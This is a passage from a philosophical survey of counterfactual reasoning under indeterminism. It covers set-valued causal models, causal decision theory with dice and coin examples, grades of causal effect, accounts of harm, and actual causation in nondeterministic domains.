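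Structural causal models, such as Gallow's, are made of variables and equations. They are a standard way to write down the causal knowledge that a thick concept needs. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), counterfactuals based on such models now dominate formal work on causal reasoning in AI. A variable with an equation is *endogenous*, and the variables that influence it directly are its parents. *Exogenous* variables have no equations and stand for background conditions, many of which nobody observes.

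We answer a question about what would have happened in three steps. First, we infer what we can about the hidden variables from what actually happened. Then we intervene by setting the action to the value we are supposing, ignoring whatever normally determines it. Finally, we use the equations to predict the result. In the side bet, a hidden variable U determines the face the die shows. The die showed a six, so we infer that U is six. We change "no bet" to "bet" and leave U alone, and the equations give a win of 12.

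*What is a Counterfactual*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which we can only partly infer the outcome of a chance event. A player wins if her guess is within one of the number rolled on a die. Mary guesses 2 and loses, but we don't see the die. It must have shown four, five or six. A guess of 4 would have won on a four or a five, so it would have given her a 2/3 chance of winning. If the dealer instead chose which hand to roll with based on the player's guess, a guess of 4 would have led to a different roll, and her chance would have been the usual 1/2. If we told a thousand players what to guess and recorded every roll and result, the records would look the same for this dealer as for one who always used the same hand. So even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to, and how often, may not tell us what would have happened on a particular occasion.

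The standard model has a problem when the agent doesn't roll the die. Its equations give a single result, so U must have a value that determines which face would have come up if she had rolled. We learn nothing about U when she declines, so our credence in each face stays at 1/6, which is correct. But the model also implies that there is a fact about how the die would have landed. With an ordinary die, this would have to include a fact about which of many possible throws she would have made. With the radioactive die, there seems to be nothing that U could describe. The model therefore commits us to the hidden facts that John Hawthorne accepts and most people find strange.

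Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, raises the same problem about a patient who receives no treatment and doesn't recover. Under the standard model, she either definitely would have recovered with treatment or definitely would not have. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn object that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future, and that doctors could not use such facts even then. Beckers notes that determinism alone would not justify the hidden variables, because the details of a deterministic world might not reduce to a few separate quantities that feed into stable equations.

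### Equations with several permitted values

Beckers lets an equation give a set of permitted values instead of a single value. For the die, the equation permits any of the six faces if somebody rolls, and only "no face" if nobody does. The model can still include exogenous variables, but the modeler no longer has to invent them to make every result certain.

A complete assignment of values to the variables is a world, and we evaluate counterfactuals at the actual one. The method has three steps:

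1. For each endogenous variable, find the values that its parents actually had. For that combination of values, replace the set of permitted values with the single value that actually occurred. Leave the equation unchanged for every other combination.
2. Set the action to the value we are supposing and discard its own equation.
3. Find every world that satisfies the resulting equations and has the same exogenous values as the actual world.

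"If A, would C" is true if C holds in all of these worlds, and "if A, might C" is true if it holds in at least one. The first step, which Beckers calls the actualized refinement, builds into the equations how they happened to behave on this occasion.

For the declined roll, let R record whether the agent rolls, D the face the die shows, and W her winnings. R influences D, and D influences W. She actually declines, so R is "no", D is "no face" and W is 0. The first step changes nothing, because "no face" was already the only value permitted without a roll. When we set R to "yes", D can take any of six values, and W is 12 in one case and −1 in the other five. So she might have won and might have lost. Neither "she would have won" nor "she would not have won" is true, so conditional excluded middle fails, as it does in Lewis's theory.

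When the die is rolled and lands on two, R is "yes", D is two and W is −1. The first step leaves two as the only face permitted after a roll. Setting R to "yes" again leaves only the actual world. Beckers proves that supposing what is already true never changes anything, and regards this as an advantage because researchers who estimate causal effects treat the same principle as fundamental. The contrast between rolled and unrolled dice that bothered Bennett therefore remains.

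For the side bet, we add a variable B for whether the agent bets. The winnings depend on B and D, and D depends only on whether the other player rolls. He rolled and got a six, so the first step makes six the only face permitted after his roll. Changing B doesn't affect whether he rolls, so the die still shows a six and she wins 12.

If a colleague takes over whenever somebody bets, D depends on who rolls. The first step fixes a six only for the croupier's roll, so when we set B to "bet", the colleague rolls and all six faces are possible again. The model gives the right answer without a special rule about closeness, but only because we specified in it that the roller influences the die. As with Schaffer's repair, we have to supply the causal facts, though users of causal models don't usually expect to get them from counterfactuals.

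Beckers also develops a probabilistic version. Each equation gives the chance of each value of a variable, given the values of its parents. The first step raises the chance of the actual value to 1 when the parents have their actual values. This version gives a die that was never rolled a 1/6 chance of landing six if it had been rolled, without assuming a hidden fact about which face would have come up.

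The probabilistic version is relevant to a dispute in medicine. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 30 per cent without it, and we want the probability that a patient would recover with treatment but not without it. In a standard model, this probability could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, depending on how the hidden factors behind the two results are related. If Beckers's model contains no hidden variables, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 42 per cent. Ordinary data are then enough to give a single number, but only if the model leaves out no relevant factor, which Beckers calls a very strong assumption.

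### Tossing the same coin again

Beckers's proposal was partly a response to Barbero's *On the logic of interventionist counterfactuals under indeterministic causal laws* (2023). Barbero also allows a law to permit several results, and starts from a problem much like the side bet. Bob tosses a coin and gets heads. Alice doesn't jump, and whether she jumps has no effect on the toss. Under Halpern's usual definition of an intervention, we keep the values of the exogenous variables and recalculate everything else, so if we suppose that Alice jumps, Bob's coin could land tails. Barbero therefore keeps the values of all variables that are not causally downstream of the action.

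We can't determine from the laws alone what is downstream of an action. In another of Barbero's examples, Bob has two coins, tosses the first and gets heads. If he had tossed the second, it might have landed tails, although the laws permit both results for either coin. Both Barbero and Beckers therefore list each variable's parents separately from its law. For the same reason, we should include the change of roller, even though either person can roll any face.

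Beckers's and Barbero's rules differ on events that are downstream of the action but whose immediate causes stay the same. Suppose that the colleague takes over only for bets above 100, and the agent was considering a bet of 1. The die is downstream of the bet because the size of the bet can influence who rolls, but with a bet of 1 the croupier would still have rolled. Beckers keeps the six because the roller is the same, while Barbero's rule allows any of the six faces. Most people who share Morgenbesser's judgement will agree with Beckers here.

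The same difference affects actions that the agent actually performed. If Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads, "if she had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false on Barbero's account, because setting her action to "toss" lets the coin land either way again. Walters's objection to Schaffer also applies here. In the side bet, Barbero's account holds the six fixed if we suppose only that the agent bets, but not if we also suppose that the other player rolls.

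Beckers objects that Barbero confuses what would have happened on this toss with what would happen if Alice tossed the coin again. Barbero does write of tossing it again in the 2023 paper. The main example in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero 2026) is instead a coin that never left Alice's pocket, and the two accounts agree on that case. Barbero still treats the outcome of a toss that did occur as open, and argues that an intervention never restores the actual world, because Alice actually tossed the coin for her own reasons, whereas in the supposed world something outside the model made her do it.

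The 2026 paper also corrects the logic, because the earlier axioms allowed false conclusions. One axiom holds for a single world but can fail for a set of worlds, which Barbero uses to represent uncertainty about what happened. There are now separate systems for single worlds and for sets. The system for sets covers counterfactuals inside the consequents of other counterfactuals, such as "if she had rolled, then if she had doubled her stake, she would have won 24". Edgington's view has no ready-made theory for complicated sentences like these.

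Barbero's strongest argument for reopening past tosses is that keeping their outcomes fixed can lead to bad policy. Suppose the Swiss government decides to toss a coin and declare war on Luxembourg if it lands tails. The coin lands heads. On Beckers's account, if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been no war. Anyone who based policy on that result would conclude that such tosses are safe. Barbero's account more sensibly implies that a toss might lead to war.

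But the policy is about future tosses, and Beckers replies that counterfactuals are about the past. A second toss is a new event, so the model should include a second variable for it. The first result then stays heads, while the second can be heads or tails. Similarly, a gambler who has just rolled a two can accept that this roll would have been a two and still give her next roll a 1/6 chance of landing six.

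## Choosing between actions with several outcomes

The gambler still has to decide whether to roll. F(h, t, roll) contains one history in which she gains 12 and five in which she loses 1, while declining leaves her with 0. Suppose she ignores probabilities for now and compares only the sets of possible payoffs, {12, −1} for rolling and {0} for declining.

If she judges each action by its worst possible payoff, she declines, because −1 is less than 0. If she judges each by its best, she rolls, because 12 is more than 0. Each rule uses only one of the roll's payoffs and ignores how likely it is. She would still decline under the worst-case rule if a six paid 12 million, and she would still roll under the best-case rule if every other face cost her 12 million.

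She could take an average instead, but the result depends on what she counts. The average of the two payoffs is 5.5, while the average over the six faces is 7/6. Each face also corresponds to many histories, and closeness gives her no reason to count faces rather than payoffs or resting places.

Any rule that uses only the set of outcomes has a worse problem, which is that it ignores their probabilities. If a six has chance p, the expected payoff of rolling is 12p − (1 − p) = 13p − 1, so rolling is better than declining exactly when p is greater than 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent. A fair die is well above this threshold, but rolling a die that lands on six once in a hundred rolls loses 0.87 on average. Both dice can land on any face, so they have the same outcome set, and a rule that uses only that set can't recommend rolling the first die and declining to roll the second.

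### Six false conditionals

Gibbard and Harper bring in probabilities through the agent's credence in counterfactuals. In their theory of 1978, the value of an action A is

U(A) = Σ P(if A, would O) × V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, P is the agent's credence, and V(O) is how much she values O.

The formula handles Yudkowsky's kitten example well. It assigns the same credence to "if I petted the kitten, I would be infected" and "if I didn't pet the kitten, I would be infected", because petting the kitten has no effect on the infection. The agent's health therefore counts equally for both actions, and only the pleasure of petting the kitten affects the choice.

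It also works for the electronic die with a stored list of results. The next result is already in the machine, so either "if I rolled, I would win" or "if I rolled, I would lose" is true. If the gambler gives the first a credence of 1/6 and the second 5/6, rolling is worth 7/6.

With a genuinely random die, the set-valued rule makes all six conditionals of the form "if I rolled, it would land k" false. A gambler who knows how the game works gives each of them a credence of 0. Every term in the sum is then 0, so rolling is worth 0, the same as declining.

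Gallow gives a more alarming example in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Somebody offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take it, you will lose either $99 or $100. But "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false, so the formula values the bet at 0 and permits you to take it.

The value can also depend on how we list the outcomes. Suppose the casino changes the rules so that every face pays 12. If we list a single outcome, "she gains 12", the conditional is certainly true and rolling is worth 12. If we list each face with its payoff, all six conditionals are false and rolling is worth 0. This happens because a "would" statement about "one or two or three" can be true when the statements about one, two and three are all false, so our credence in it can exceed the sum of our credences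 in them. Cantwell (2012, *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*) considers this feature intolerable in a decision theory. We could group outcomes of equal value, which solves the problem when every face pays 12. But in the original game winning and losing have different values, so they stay separate and rolling is still worth 0.

One repair is to keep conditional excluded middle. If exactly one of the six conditionals is true in each history, the gambler can divide her credence among them as she would under any other uncertainty. She gives each 1/6, and rolling is worth 7/6 again.

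But Gallow points out that the principle alone isn't enough. Stalnaker accepts it without counting any of the six conditionals as true, so the gambler could still give each a credence of 0. The formula needs the stronger assumption that, for every history and every available action, there is one particular outcome that would have come about. Gallow calls this counterfactual determinacy. On this assumption, there is a hidden fact about which face an unrolled die would have shown. Hedden, who defended the formula in 2023, finds the assumption attractive, but anyone who doubts that such facts exist needs another repair.

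### Conditionals about chances

In a 1981 article, Lewis keeps the set-valued rule but uses conditionals about chances instead of outcomes. "If she rolled, it would land six" is false, but "if she rolled, a six would have a chance of 1/6" can be true. It can hold in all six histories because they differ only in how the die lands and share the same chances beforehand.

Lewis builds the theory on what he calls dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. In the die game, one hypothesis could be that the die is fair, so that rolling would give her a 1/6 chance of winning 12 and a 5/6 chance of losing 1, while declining would give her 0. Another could be that the die is loaded, so that rolling would give her a 1/2 chance of a six. She doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but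 only one can be, and her choice doesn't affect which.

The value of an action is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and V(A and K) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true. When she is certain that the die is fair, rolling is worth 13/6 − 1, or about 1.17. Suppose that she instead gives a credence of 1/2 to each hypothesis. Rolling is worth 7/6 if the die is fair and 5.5 if it is loaded, and the average is about 3.33. We can also get this from the average chance of a six, which is 1/3, since 13/3 − 1 is about 3.33.

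It matters that P(K) is her present credence, not her credence given that she does A. Someone who avoids the kitten reasons that, supposing she pets it, she is more likely to be infected. Under Lewis's formula, that supposition does not change her credence in any hypothesis, and she considers only what petting the kitten would achieve if each hypothesis were true.

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous. His hypotheses describe the factors that matter to the outcome but lie outside the agent's influence. These hypotheses may be more detailed than Lewis's, but Gallow proves that the extra detail doesn't change the value of an action as long as the agent has no news from the future. For example, the gambler could split "the die is fair" into a version where the die is red and a version where it is white, and rolling would have the same value.

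Lewis's formula can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain she won't take. If the gambler gives rolling a probability of 0, then V(roll and K) is undefined, just as conditional probability was. Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago*, which publishes part of his 1982 correspondence with Lewis, that Lewis had to assume that agents are never absolutely certain what they will do. Lewis objected to such certainty because it amounts to resolving never to change one's mind. But even if agents should avoid it, a gambler who is certain still has to decide what to do.

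The chances may also be unsettled. Suppose a tray holds a fair die and a loaded one. The gambler declines to roll, and nothing about her or the tray settles which die she would have picked up. The chance of a six is 1/6 in some of the closest histories and 1/2 in others. Neither "if she had rolled, the chance of a six would have been 1/6" nor the same claim with 1/2 is true, so the original problem arises again for chances.

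Lewis assumed, "not without misgivings", that this never happens. Cantwell suspects that the assumption amounts to saying there is always a single closest history, which Lewis had denied. James Joyce, who gave causal decision theory one of its most developed formulations in 1999, thinks the problem does arise. He asks how likely your next child would be to become a dentist if you had one more child than you ever actually do, and he thinks the question has no answer.

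In such cases, Joyce's theory only requires the agent's probabilities to stay within limits. The probability of a six, supposing that she rolls, must be at least her expected chance of a six, counting histories with no settled chance as 0, and at most 1 minus her expected chance of the other faces, counted in the same way. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the tray holds a single fair die and 20 per cent confident that it holds the two dice. The lower limit is 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.8 × 5/6, or about 0.33. Rolling is therefore worth between 0.73 and 3.33, and she should roll whichever value in this range is right. The lower limit is lower than it needs to be, though, because even the worse of the two dice gives a six a chance of 1/6.

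### Moving probability between histories

Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel both use imaging, which appeared earlier with Pearl's taxi drivers. In Lewis's original version, we suppose an action by moving all the probability of each history in which the agent doesn't perform it to the closest history in which she does. This assumes that there is only one closest history. A more general version, from Gärdenfors's *Imaging and conditionalization*, allows a history's probability to be divided among several others. Schwarz notes that Lewis and many others also accepted this version.

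For each history h, let w(h, h′) be the share of its probability that goes to h′. The shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and only members of F(h, t, a) get any. The probability of h′ on the supposition that the agent does a is then

Pₐ(h′) = Σ P(h) × w(h, h′),

where the sum runs over all histories h. If the gambler gives a probability of 60 per cent to a history in which she declines a fair die, for example, each of the six closest histories with a roll gets 10 per cent. The value of an action is the sum of Pₐ(h′) × V(h′) over all histories h′.

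This gives a different answer from conditional probability whenever the action is evidence about something it doesn't influence. Suppose the casino puts out the loaded die on half of all evenings. The gambler can't tell the dice apart, but without her noticing, the way the loaded die moves in the croupier's hand attracts her to the game. She rolls on four-fifths of the evenings with the loaded die and on one-fifth of the evenings with the fair one. Before she decides, her probabilities are those in the first row:

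| | Loaded, rolls | Loaded, declines | Fair, rolls | Fair, declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Conditioning on a roll | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Imaging on a roll | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Conditioning discards the histories in which she declines and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so her credence in the loaded die rises to 0.8. The probability of a six becomes 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.43, and rolling is worth about 4.63. Imaging moves the probability of each history in which she declines to histories with the same die, so her credence in the loaded die stays at 1/2 and rolling is worth 3.33.

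Both numbers are positive, so she rolls in either case. But if the casino charged 4 for a roll, its value would be 0.63 under conditioning and −0.67 under imaging. A defender of conditioning could reply that, if her habits didn't change, the rolls she paid for would earn her an average of 0.63 each. But if she decided to roll every evening for this reason, she would also roll on the evenings when a fair die would have put her off, and she would lose an average of 0.67 per roll. If she notices that she feels drawn to the game, she has ordinary evidence about the die before she acts. She should then raise her credence that it is loaded, and both methods should start from that higher credence.

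### How to divide the probability

Flaminio, Godo and Rosella observe that conditioning requires only a probability function, while imaging also requires a relation of closeness between worlds. When several histories tie for closest, we also need to know how much probability each one gets.

Equal shares are right only for a fair die, because they give a six a probability of 1/6 however the die is loaded. Rens, Meyer and colleagues propose a form of imaging in which the amount of probability that moves between two worlds depends on how similar they are. This may be reasonable for their subject, which is how people revise their beliefs. It doesn't suit the die game, because loading a die to land on six 90 per cent of the time doesn't make a history with a six any more similar to one in which nobody rolled.

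Pearl uses the probabilities the histories had to begin with. He shows that intervening in a causal model is a kind of imaging if two conditions hold:

1. Histories with the same past are equally similar to any given history.
2. When a history's probability moves to several equally similar histories, each gets a share in proportion to its own earlier probability.

"The past" covers every variable in the model that the action can't affect. In the side bet, it therefore includes the other player's roll, even though he rolls after the agent chooses.

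We can check this on the evenings with two dice, where the past is whether the die is loaded. The gambler declines a loaded die with a probability of 10 per cent. The first condition requires all of this to move to histories in which she rolls a loaded die. Those with a six and those without had 20 per cent each, so the second condition gives each group half of the 10, which brings each to 25 per cent. She declines a fair die with a probability of 40 per cent. Histories in which she rolls a fair die had 1.67 per cent with a six and 8.33 per cent without, so the 40 is divided in the ratio one to five, which brings the totals to 8.33 and 41.67 per cent. The probability of a six is now 25 + 8.33, or about 33.3 per cent, so rolling is worth 3.33.

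An intervention gives the same result in one step. If x is the action, z the past and y everything the action might affect, the probability of x, y and z after the intervention is P(x, y, z) / P(x | z). For a six with the loaded die, that is 20 per cent divided by 0.8, or 25 per cent. For a six with the fair die, it is 1.67 per cent divided by 0.2, or 8.33 per cent.

The two always agree. Among histories with a particular past z, those that lack the action have a total probability of P(z) × (1 − P(x | z)). A fraction P(y | x, z) of this goes to the histories with the action and the result y, which already had probability P(x, y, z). Their new total is P(y | x, z) × P(z), which equals P(x, y, z) / P(x | z).

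Transferring each history's probability separately gives the same result as pooling the probabilities of all histories with the same past and then dividing the total. Pearl notes that we can't tell the two methods apart for simple actions. The gambler can therefore work out what rolling is worth without knowing which histories are closest to any particular history in which she declines, as long as she knows what she can't affect.

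Pearl's second condition fails if the gambler is certain that she will decline, because it requires dividing by the prior probability of the histories with a roll, which is then zero. Sobel's method still works because the shares for each history are the chances that each result would have if the agent acted. The gambler can know that a die would have a 1/6 chance of landing on six even if she is certain that she will never roll it.

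### News from the future

Lewis thought his theory and Sobel's give the same results unless someone has foreknowledge of a chance event. Suppose the gambler knows the die is fair but also trusts a seer who has told her that she will get a six if she rolls. Rolling is worth 1.17 if the shares are chances, but nearly 12 if they are her credences given that she rolls and that the die is fair.

In a letter that Rabinowicz includes, Lewis says that he doesn't intend his theory to cover such cases. He thinks that news from the future is logically possible and that a rational person could have good evidence for it, but he finds it unclear what she should do with it. In his example, you are about to go into battle. Armour would greatly improve your chances of survival but would cost everything you have. You know from an excellent source that you will survive, but not whether you will be wearing the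 armour. Lewis has no idea whether it is rational to buy it. Others are more hopeful, and *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of causal decision theory on which foreknowledge raises no new difficulties.

The letter also covers cases where somebody does roll the dice. According to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if the gambler rolls a two, the only closest history with a roll is the actual one. If the shares followed closeness, all of this history's probability would stay where it is, as though rolling a two had been certain. Lewis therefore treats closeness and the shares separately. In his example, a fair coin is about to land heads, so it is true that if somebody tossed it, it would land heads, but the shares are still 50 per cent each for heads and tails.

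Rabinowicz had shown why Lewis needs this separation. Suppose the actual result got the whole share whenever the gambler rolled. One face would then have a share of 1 in every history with a roll, so the hypothesis "each face would have a chance of 1/6" would be false in all of them. Lewis's formula uses the value of rolling when that hypothesis is true, but there would be no histories with a roll in which it was true.

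Rabinowicz prefers to give up Lewis's formula and let the shares, which he calls centred chances, reflect what actually happened. His example has two coins. The first lands heads with a chance of 1/2 and will be tossed in any case. The second lands heads with a chance of 1/3 and is tossed only if the agent bets. A bet wins if the coins match, so before either toss, its chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. The agent declines, and the first coin lands heads. If she had bet, she would have needed heads from the second coin, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3. The first coin is like the die in the side bet, and the second is like the die that nobody rolled.

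Centred chances seldom change what an agent should do, because she normally doesn't know the results when she chooses, and the centred chances she considers possible have the same average as the ordinary ones. They do change the utility an action has in a particular history. If the gambler rolls and gets a two, rolling has a utility of −1 in that history, though it was worth 1.17 when she decided. Rabinowicz thinks this suits a utilitarian who judges actions by all the facts, including later ones, and who would call a losing bet wrong however good the odds were.

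### Choices that are still open

Cantwell wants to return to Gibbard and Harper's idea that an agent should weigh outcomes by her credence in conditionals. He combines a branching tree of histories with Stalnaker's later theory, which allows several acceptable ways of making closeness precise. Given an action, each selection function picks one history in which the agent performs it, from those that still pass through the present moment. Conditionals are true or false at a point, which consists of a history, a moment and a selection function. Suppose the gambler will decline to roll. "If I roll, the die will land six" is true at a point whose selection function picks a history in which she rolls a six, and false at one whose function picks a history in which she rolls a two.

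The agent divides her credence among the points. Cantwell proves that her credence in "if A, then B" equals the probability of B after imaging on A whenever both are defined. Her credences in the six conditionals about the die therefore add up to 1, and the value of rolling no longer depends on how we list the outcomes. But the theory doesn't imply that she should give equal credence to each of the six selections. She still needs to know that the die is fair.

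Lewis had objected that, for a coin whose landing is a matter of chance, "if it is tossed, it will land heads" is false. Cantwell compares this conditional to a prediction. Someone might sensibly guess that a heavily biased coin will land heads if tossed, and if it does land heads, the guess was correct, although nothing had yet determined the outcome when they made it.

Cantwell uses "if I roll, it will" instead of "if I rolled, it would" because the second form lets people reason backwards. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone may think that if she were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it. "If I roll, it will" concerns only futures that are still open, which all share the actual past.

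This restriction has an odd consequence when the agent believes that something has already settled what she will do, although she doesn't know what it is. If she is going to decline, no open future contains a roll, and "if I roll, it will land six" is neither true nor false. Cantwell ignores points where the conditional is neither true nor false when he calculates her credence in it, so only the histories in which she rolls count, and her credence is the ordinary conditional probability of a six given that she rolls.

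For the gambler with the two dice, rolling is worth 3.33 if she thinks her choice is open and 4.63 if she thinks it is already settled. If a roll costs 4, she should refuse in the first case and pay in the second. Similarly, Cantwell's theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the choice is open, and only the closed box if it isn't.

Cantwell thinks that distinguishing the two situations helps to answer some criticisms of causal decision theory. In Andy Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to risk his own life. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. According to standard causal decision theory, he should press it, which Egan thinks is plainly wrong. With Cantwell's illustrative figures, pressing the button has about an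 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Paul's choice is open, and about a 2 per cent chance if it is settled. Egan's verdict is therefore right if the choice is settled, but Egan doesn't specify whether it is.

However, it is hard to see why this should matter to someone making a decision. If the person with the kitten came to believe that her choice was already settled, then under the theory she should treat petting the kitten as evidence of infection, and she might leave it alone. But she had been willing to pet it because doing so couldn't infect her, and her new belief gives her no reason to think that it can.

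## Saying what a choice affects

The person with the kitten was right to disregard her health, because petting the kitten doesn't affect it. If every action had just one possible result, then in any choice between two actions, whatever differed between their revised histories would depend on the choice. But for the gambler we have to compare sets of histories, and two sets can differ in more than one way.

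Suppose an agent is choosing between actions a and b, and we are interested in some fact, such as "she wins 12". We can distinguish three grades of effect:

1. The choice *settles* the fact if it holds in every history in one outcome set and in none in the other.
2. The choice *opens* a possibility if the fact holds in some but not all histories in one set, and in none in the other.
3. The choice *shifts a chance* if the fact holds in some but not all histories in both sets, and has more weight in one than in the other.

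Suppose the gambler can also swap the fair die for a loaded one that lands on six half the time. Her choices then have these effects:

| Fact | Declining or rolling | Rolling the fair die or the loaded one |
|---|---|---|
| A die lands on the table | Rolling settles it | No effect |
| She goes home with exactly the money she brought | Declining settles it | No effect |
| She wins 12 | Rolling opens the possibility | The chance shifts from 1/6 to 1/2 |
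| The casino closes at midnight | No effect | No effect |

A fact can also hold in every history in one set but only some in the other. "She does not win" holds in every history in which she declines and in five of the six in which she rolls. The simplest way to describe this is that rolling makes it possible for her to win.

An effect with a lower grade can matter more than one with a higher grade. Rolling a die that lands on six once in a million rolls makes winning possible, while swapping in the loaded die only changes the chance of winning, but the swap is worth far more to her. Counting very unlikely histories can also change an effect's grade. If we include histories in which the die never comes down, rolling no longer settles that it lands, but only raises the chance from 0 to almost 1.

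The sets have to include everything that could have happened when she chose. If she rolls the fair die and gets a two, Stalnaker's rule leaves only the two in the fair die's set, while the loaded die's set still contains all six faces. Switching to the loaded die would then seem to make a six possible, although a six was possible with the fair die too. To compare the options properly, we have to ignore that rule.

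### Which result goes with which

Suppose that she rolled a fair die with her right hand and wonders whether her left hand would have given a different face. Each hand's outcome set contains all six faces, each with weight 1/6, so the choice of hand has no effect of any grade on the face. She may still be right to think that the other hand would probably have changed the result, but the two sets don't tell us how probable this is because they don't specify which left-hand face goes with each right-hand face.

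Even when every face has a chance of 1/6 with either hand, the probability that the two hands give different faces can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the left hand always gives the same face as the right, and 1 if the left hand always gives the next number up, with one following six. Both rules are consistent with those chances. If the first rule applies with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q, the faces differ with probability q. If the two results are independent, all 36 pairs of faces are equally likely and six of them match, so the probability of different faces is 30/36, or 5/6.

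If we know the causes, we can sometimes work out which answer is right. If the face depends only on an atom that would have decayed at the same moment whichever hand she used, we should keep the face fixed, as in the side bet, and answer 0. If the left hand would have started a separate chance process, the natural answer is 5/6, the chance that a new roll would not match the face she got.

We can say more about the loaded die because the chances differ. The probability that the loading makes the difference, so that the loaded die lands on six and the fair one would not have, is between 1/3 and 1/2. To see why, let x be the probability that both would land on six. The loaded die lands on six with probability 1/2, so the probability that only the loaded die does is 1/2 − x. The fair die lands on six with probability 1/6, so x is at most 1/6. It can be as low as 0 because 1/2 and 1/6 add up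 to less than 1.

| How the sixes overlap | Both dice | Loaded die only | Fair die only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independently | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Never | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In every row, the probability that the loading produces a six exceeds the probability that it prevents one by 1/3. This difference is the shift in the chance of a six, so the shift gives the loading's net effect but not how often it produces or prevents a six.

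If the gambler has already rolled a six with the loaded die, we divide the second column by 1/2. The probability that the fair die would not have landed on six is then between 2/3 and 1. A casino that wanted its money back could therefore show that she would probably have lost with a fair die, whatever the right pairing is. If the loading had raised the chance of a six only to 1/4, the same calculation would give a range from 1/3 to 1, and the casino could not show from the chances alone that she would probably have lost.

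An agent who goes by expected payoff doesn't need a pairing, because she averages over each set separately. The pairing matters to anyone who thinks that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a Russian roulette player who can switch from a six-chamber gun to a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the results are independent, switching saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused as −2, switching is worth 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so by this count the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

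This recommendation depends on assuming independence. If anyone the seven-chamber gun would kill would also have died with the other gun, switching never kills a player who would have lived. It saves a player with probability 1/42, so it is worth +1/42. Each gun's chance of killing a player is the same with or without independence, so we could not use a record of deaths to decide which calculation to use.

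Koch and colleagues defend such values for doctors, who might reasonably prefer standard care because of the principle "first, do no harm". *The Application Matters* replies that the principle is about a doctor's commitment to each patient and is not a formula for choosing treatments. Even if that reply is wrong about medicine, a doctor using the principle as a formula would still need to know how the outcomes pair up.

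### Comparing what happened with a set

On a popular account of harm, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, examine what happens to this account when there are several closest histories. Their example is Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to drive. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang that will enslave her. She dies before she reaches the junction. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 on the first road and −5 on the second, her death is somewhere between a harm of 5 and a benefit of 5, and there is no fact about where in that range it falls.

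Pitcovski and Peet find this acceptable for Ruth, but quantum mechanics makes it a problem for everyone. When someone dies at 20, a few of the closest histories in which they survive contain a freak event in the brain that leaves them in agony for life. The account then doesn't imply that the death definitely harmed them, or that any other event definitely harmed anyone.

One solution is to say that a single history is closest, as a brute fact. But then we could never know that a famine had harmed its victims, because for all we know the closest history without it was a freak one in which they were even worse off. We could instead go by what happens in most of the closest histories, or treat freak histories as more distant. Pitcovski and Peet argue that these alternatives give strange results when the actual history is itself improbable.

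The die game shows the problem with judging an action by what happens in most of the closest histories, even when no freak events are involved. Suppose the gambler rolls a six. Rolling benefited her, because she would have gained nothing by declining. But if she had declined, that would also have benefited her, because among the histories in which she rolls, she loses money in most of those closest to the one in which she declines. If rolling was good for her, we would expect declining to have been bad. Pitcovski and Peet think the best response may be to give up this account of harm, though they know of no other that explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

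### Causes of what we have observed

We often know what an agent did and how things turned out, but not what happened in between. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) defines causes for such cases in the situation calculus, a logical language that represents a situation by the actions leading up to it. The agent chooses each action and the environment determines the reaction, so a sequence of actions produces a tree of possible executions. In the die game, "roll" is the action and the face that comes up is the reaction.

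The definitions start with a single execution in which we know every reaction. An action directly causes an effect if the effect was absent before the action, was present after it, and stayed present until the end of the execution. An earlier action is an indirect cause if it made the direct cause possible or created the conditions under which the direct cause had its effect.

When we don't know the reactions, we discard every execution that ends without the effect, since we have observed the effect. An action *certainly causes* the effect if it is a cause in all the remaining executions. It *possibly causes* the effect if it is a cause in at least one.

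In their example, a robot sends a message and then moves from location 0 to 1, then to 2, and then to 3. Locations 1 and 2 are risky. The robot may become vulnerable to attack when it enters either one, and once vulnerable, it stays vulnerable. After these moves, we find that the robot is vulnerable.

- The first move certainly caused this. Either the robot became vulnerable at location 1, or it became vulnerable at location 2, which it could reach only by going to location 1 first.
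- The second move possibly caused it, but not certainly, because the robot may already have been vulnerable.
- The message and the last move are not causes in any execution.

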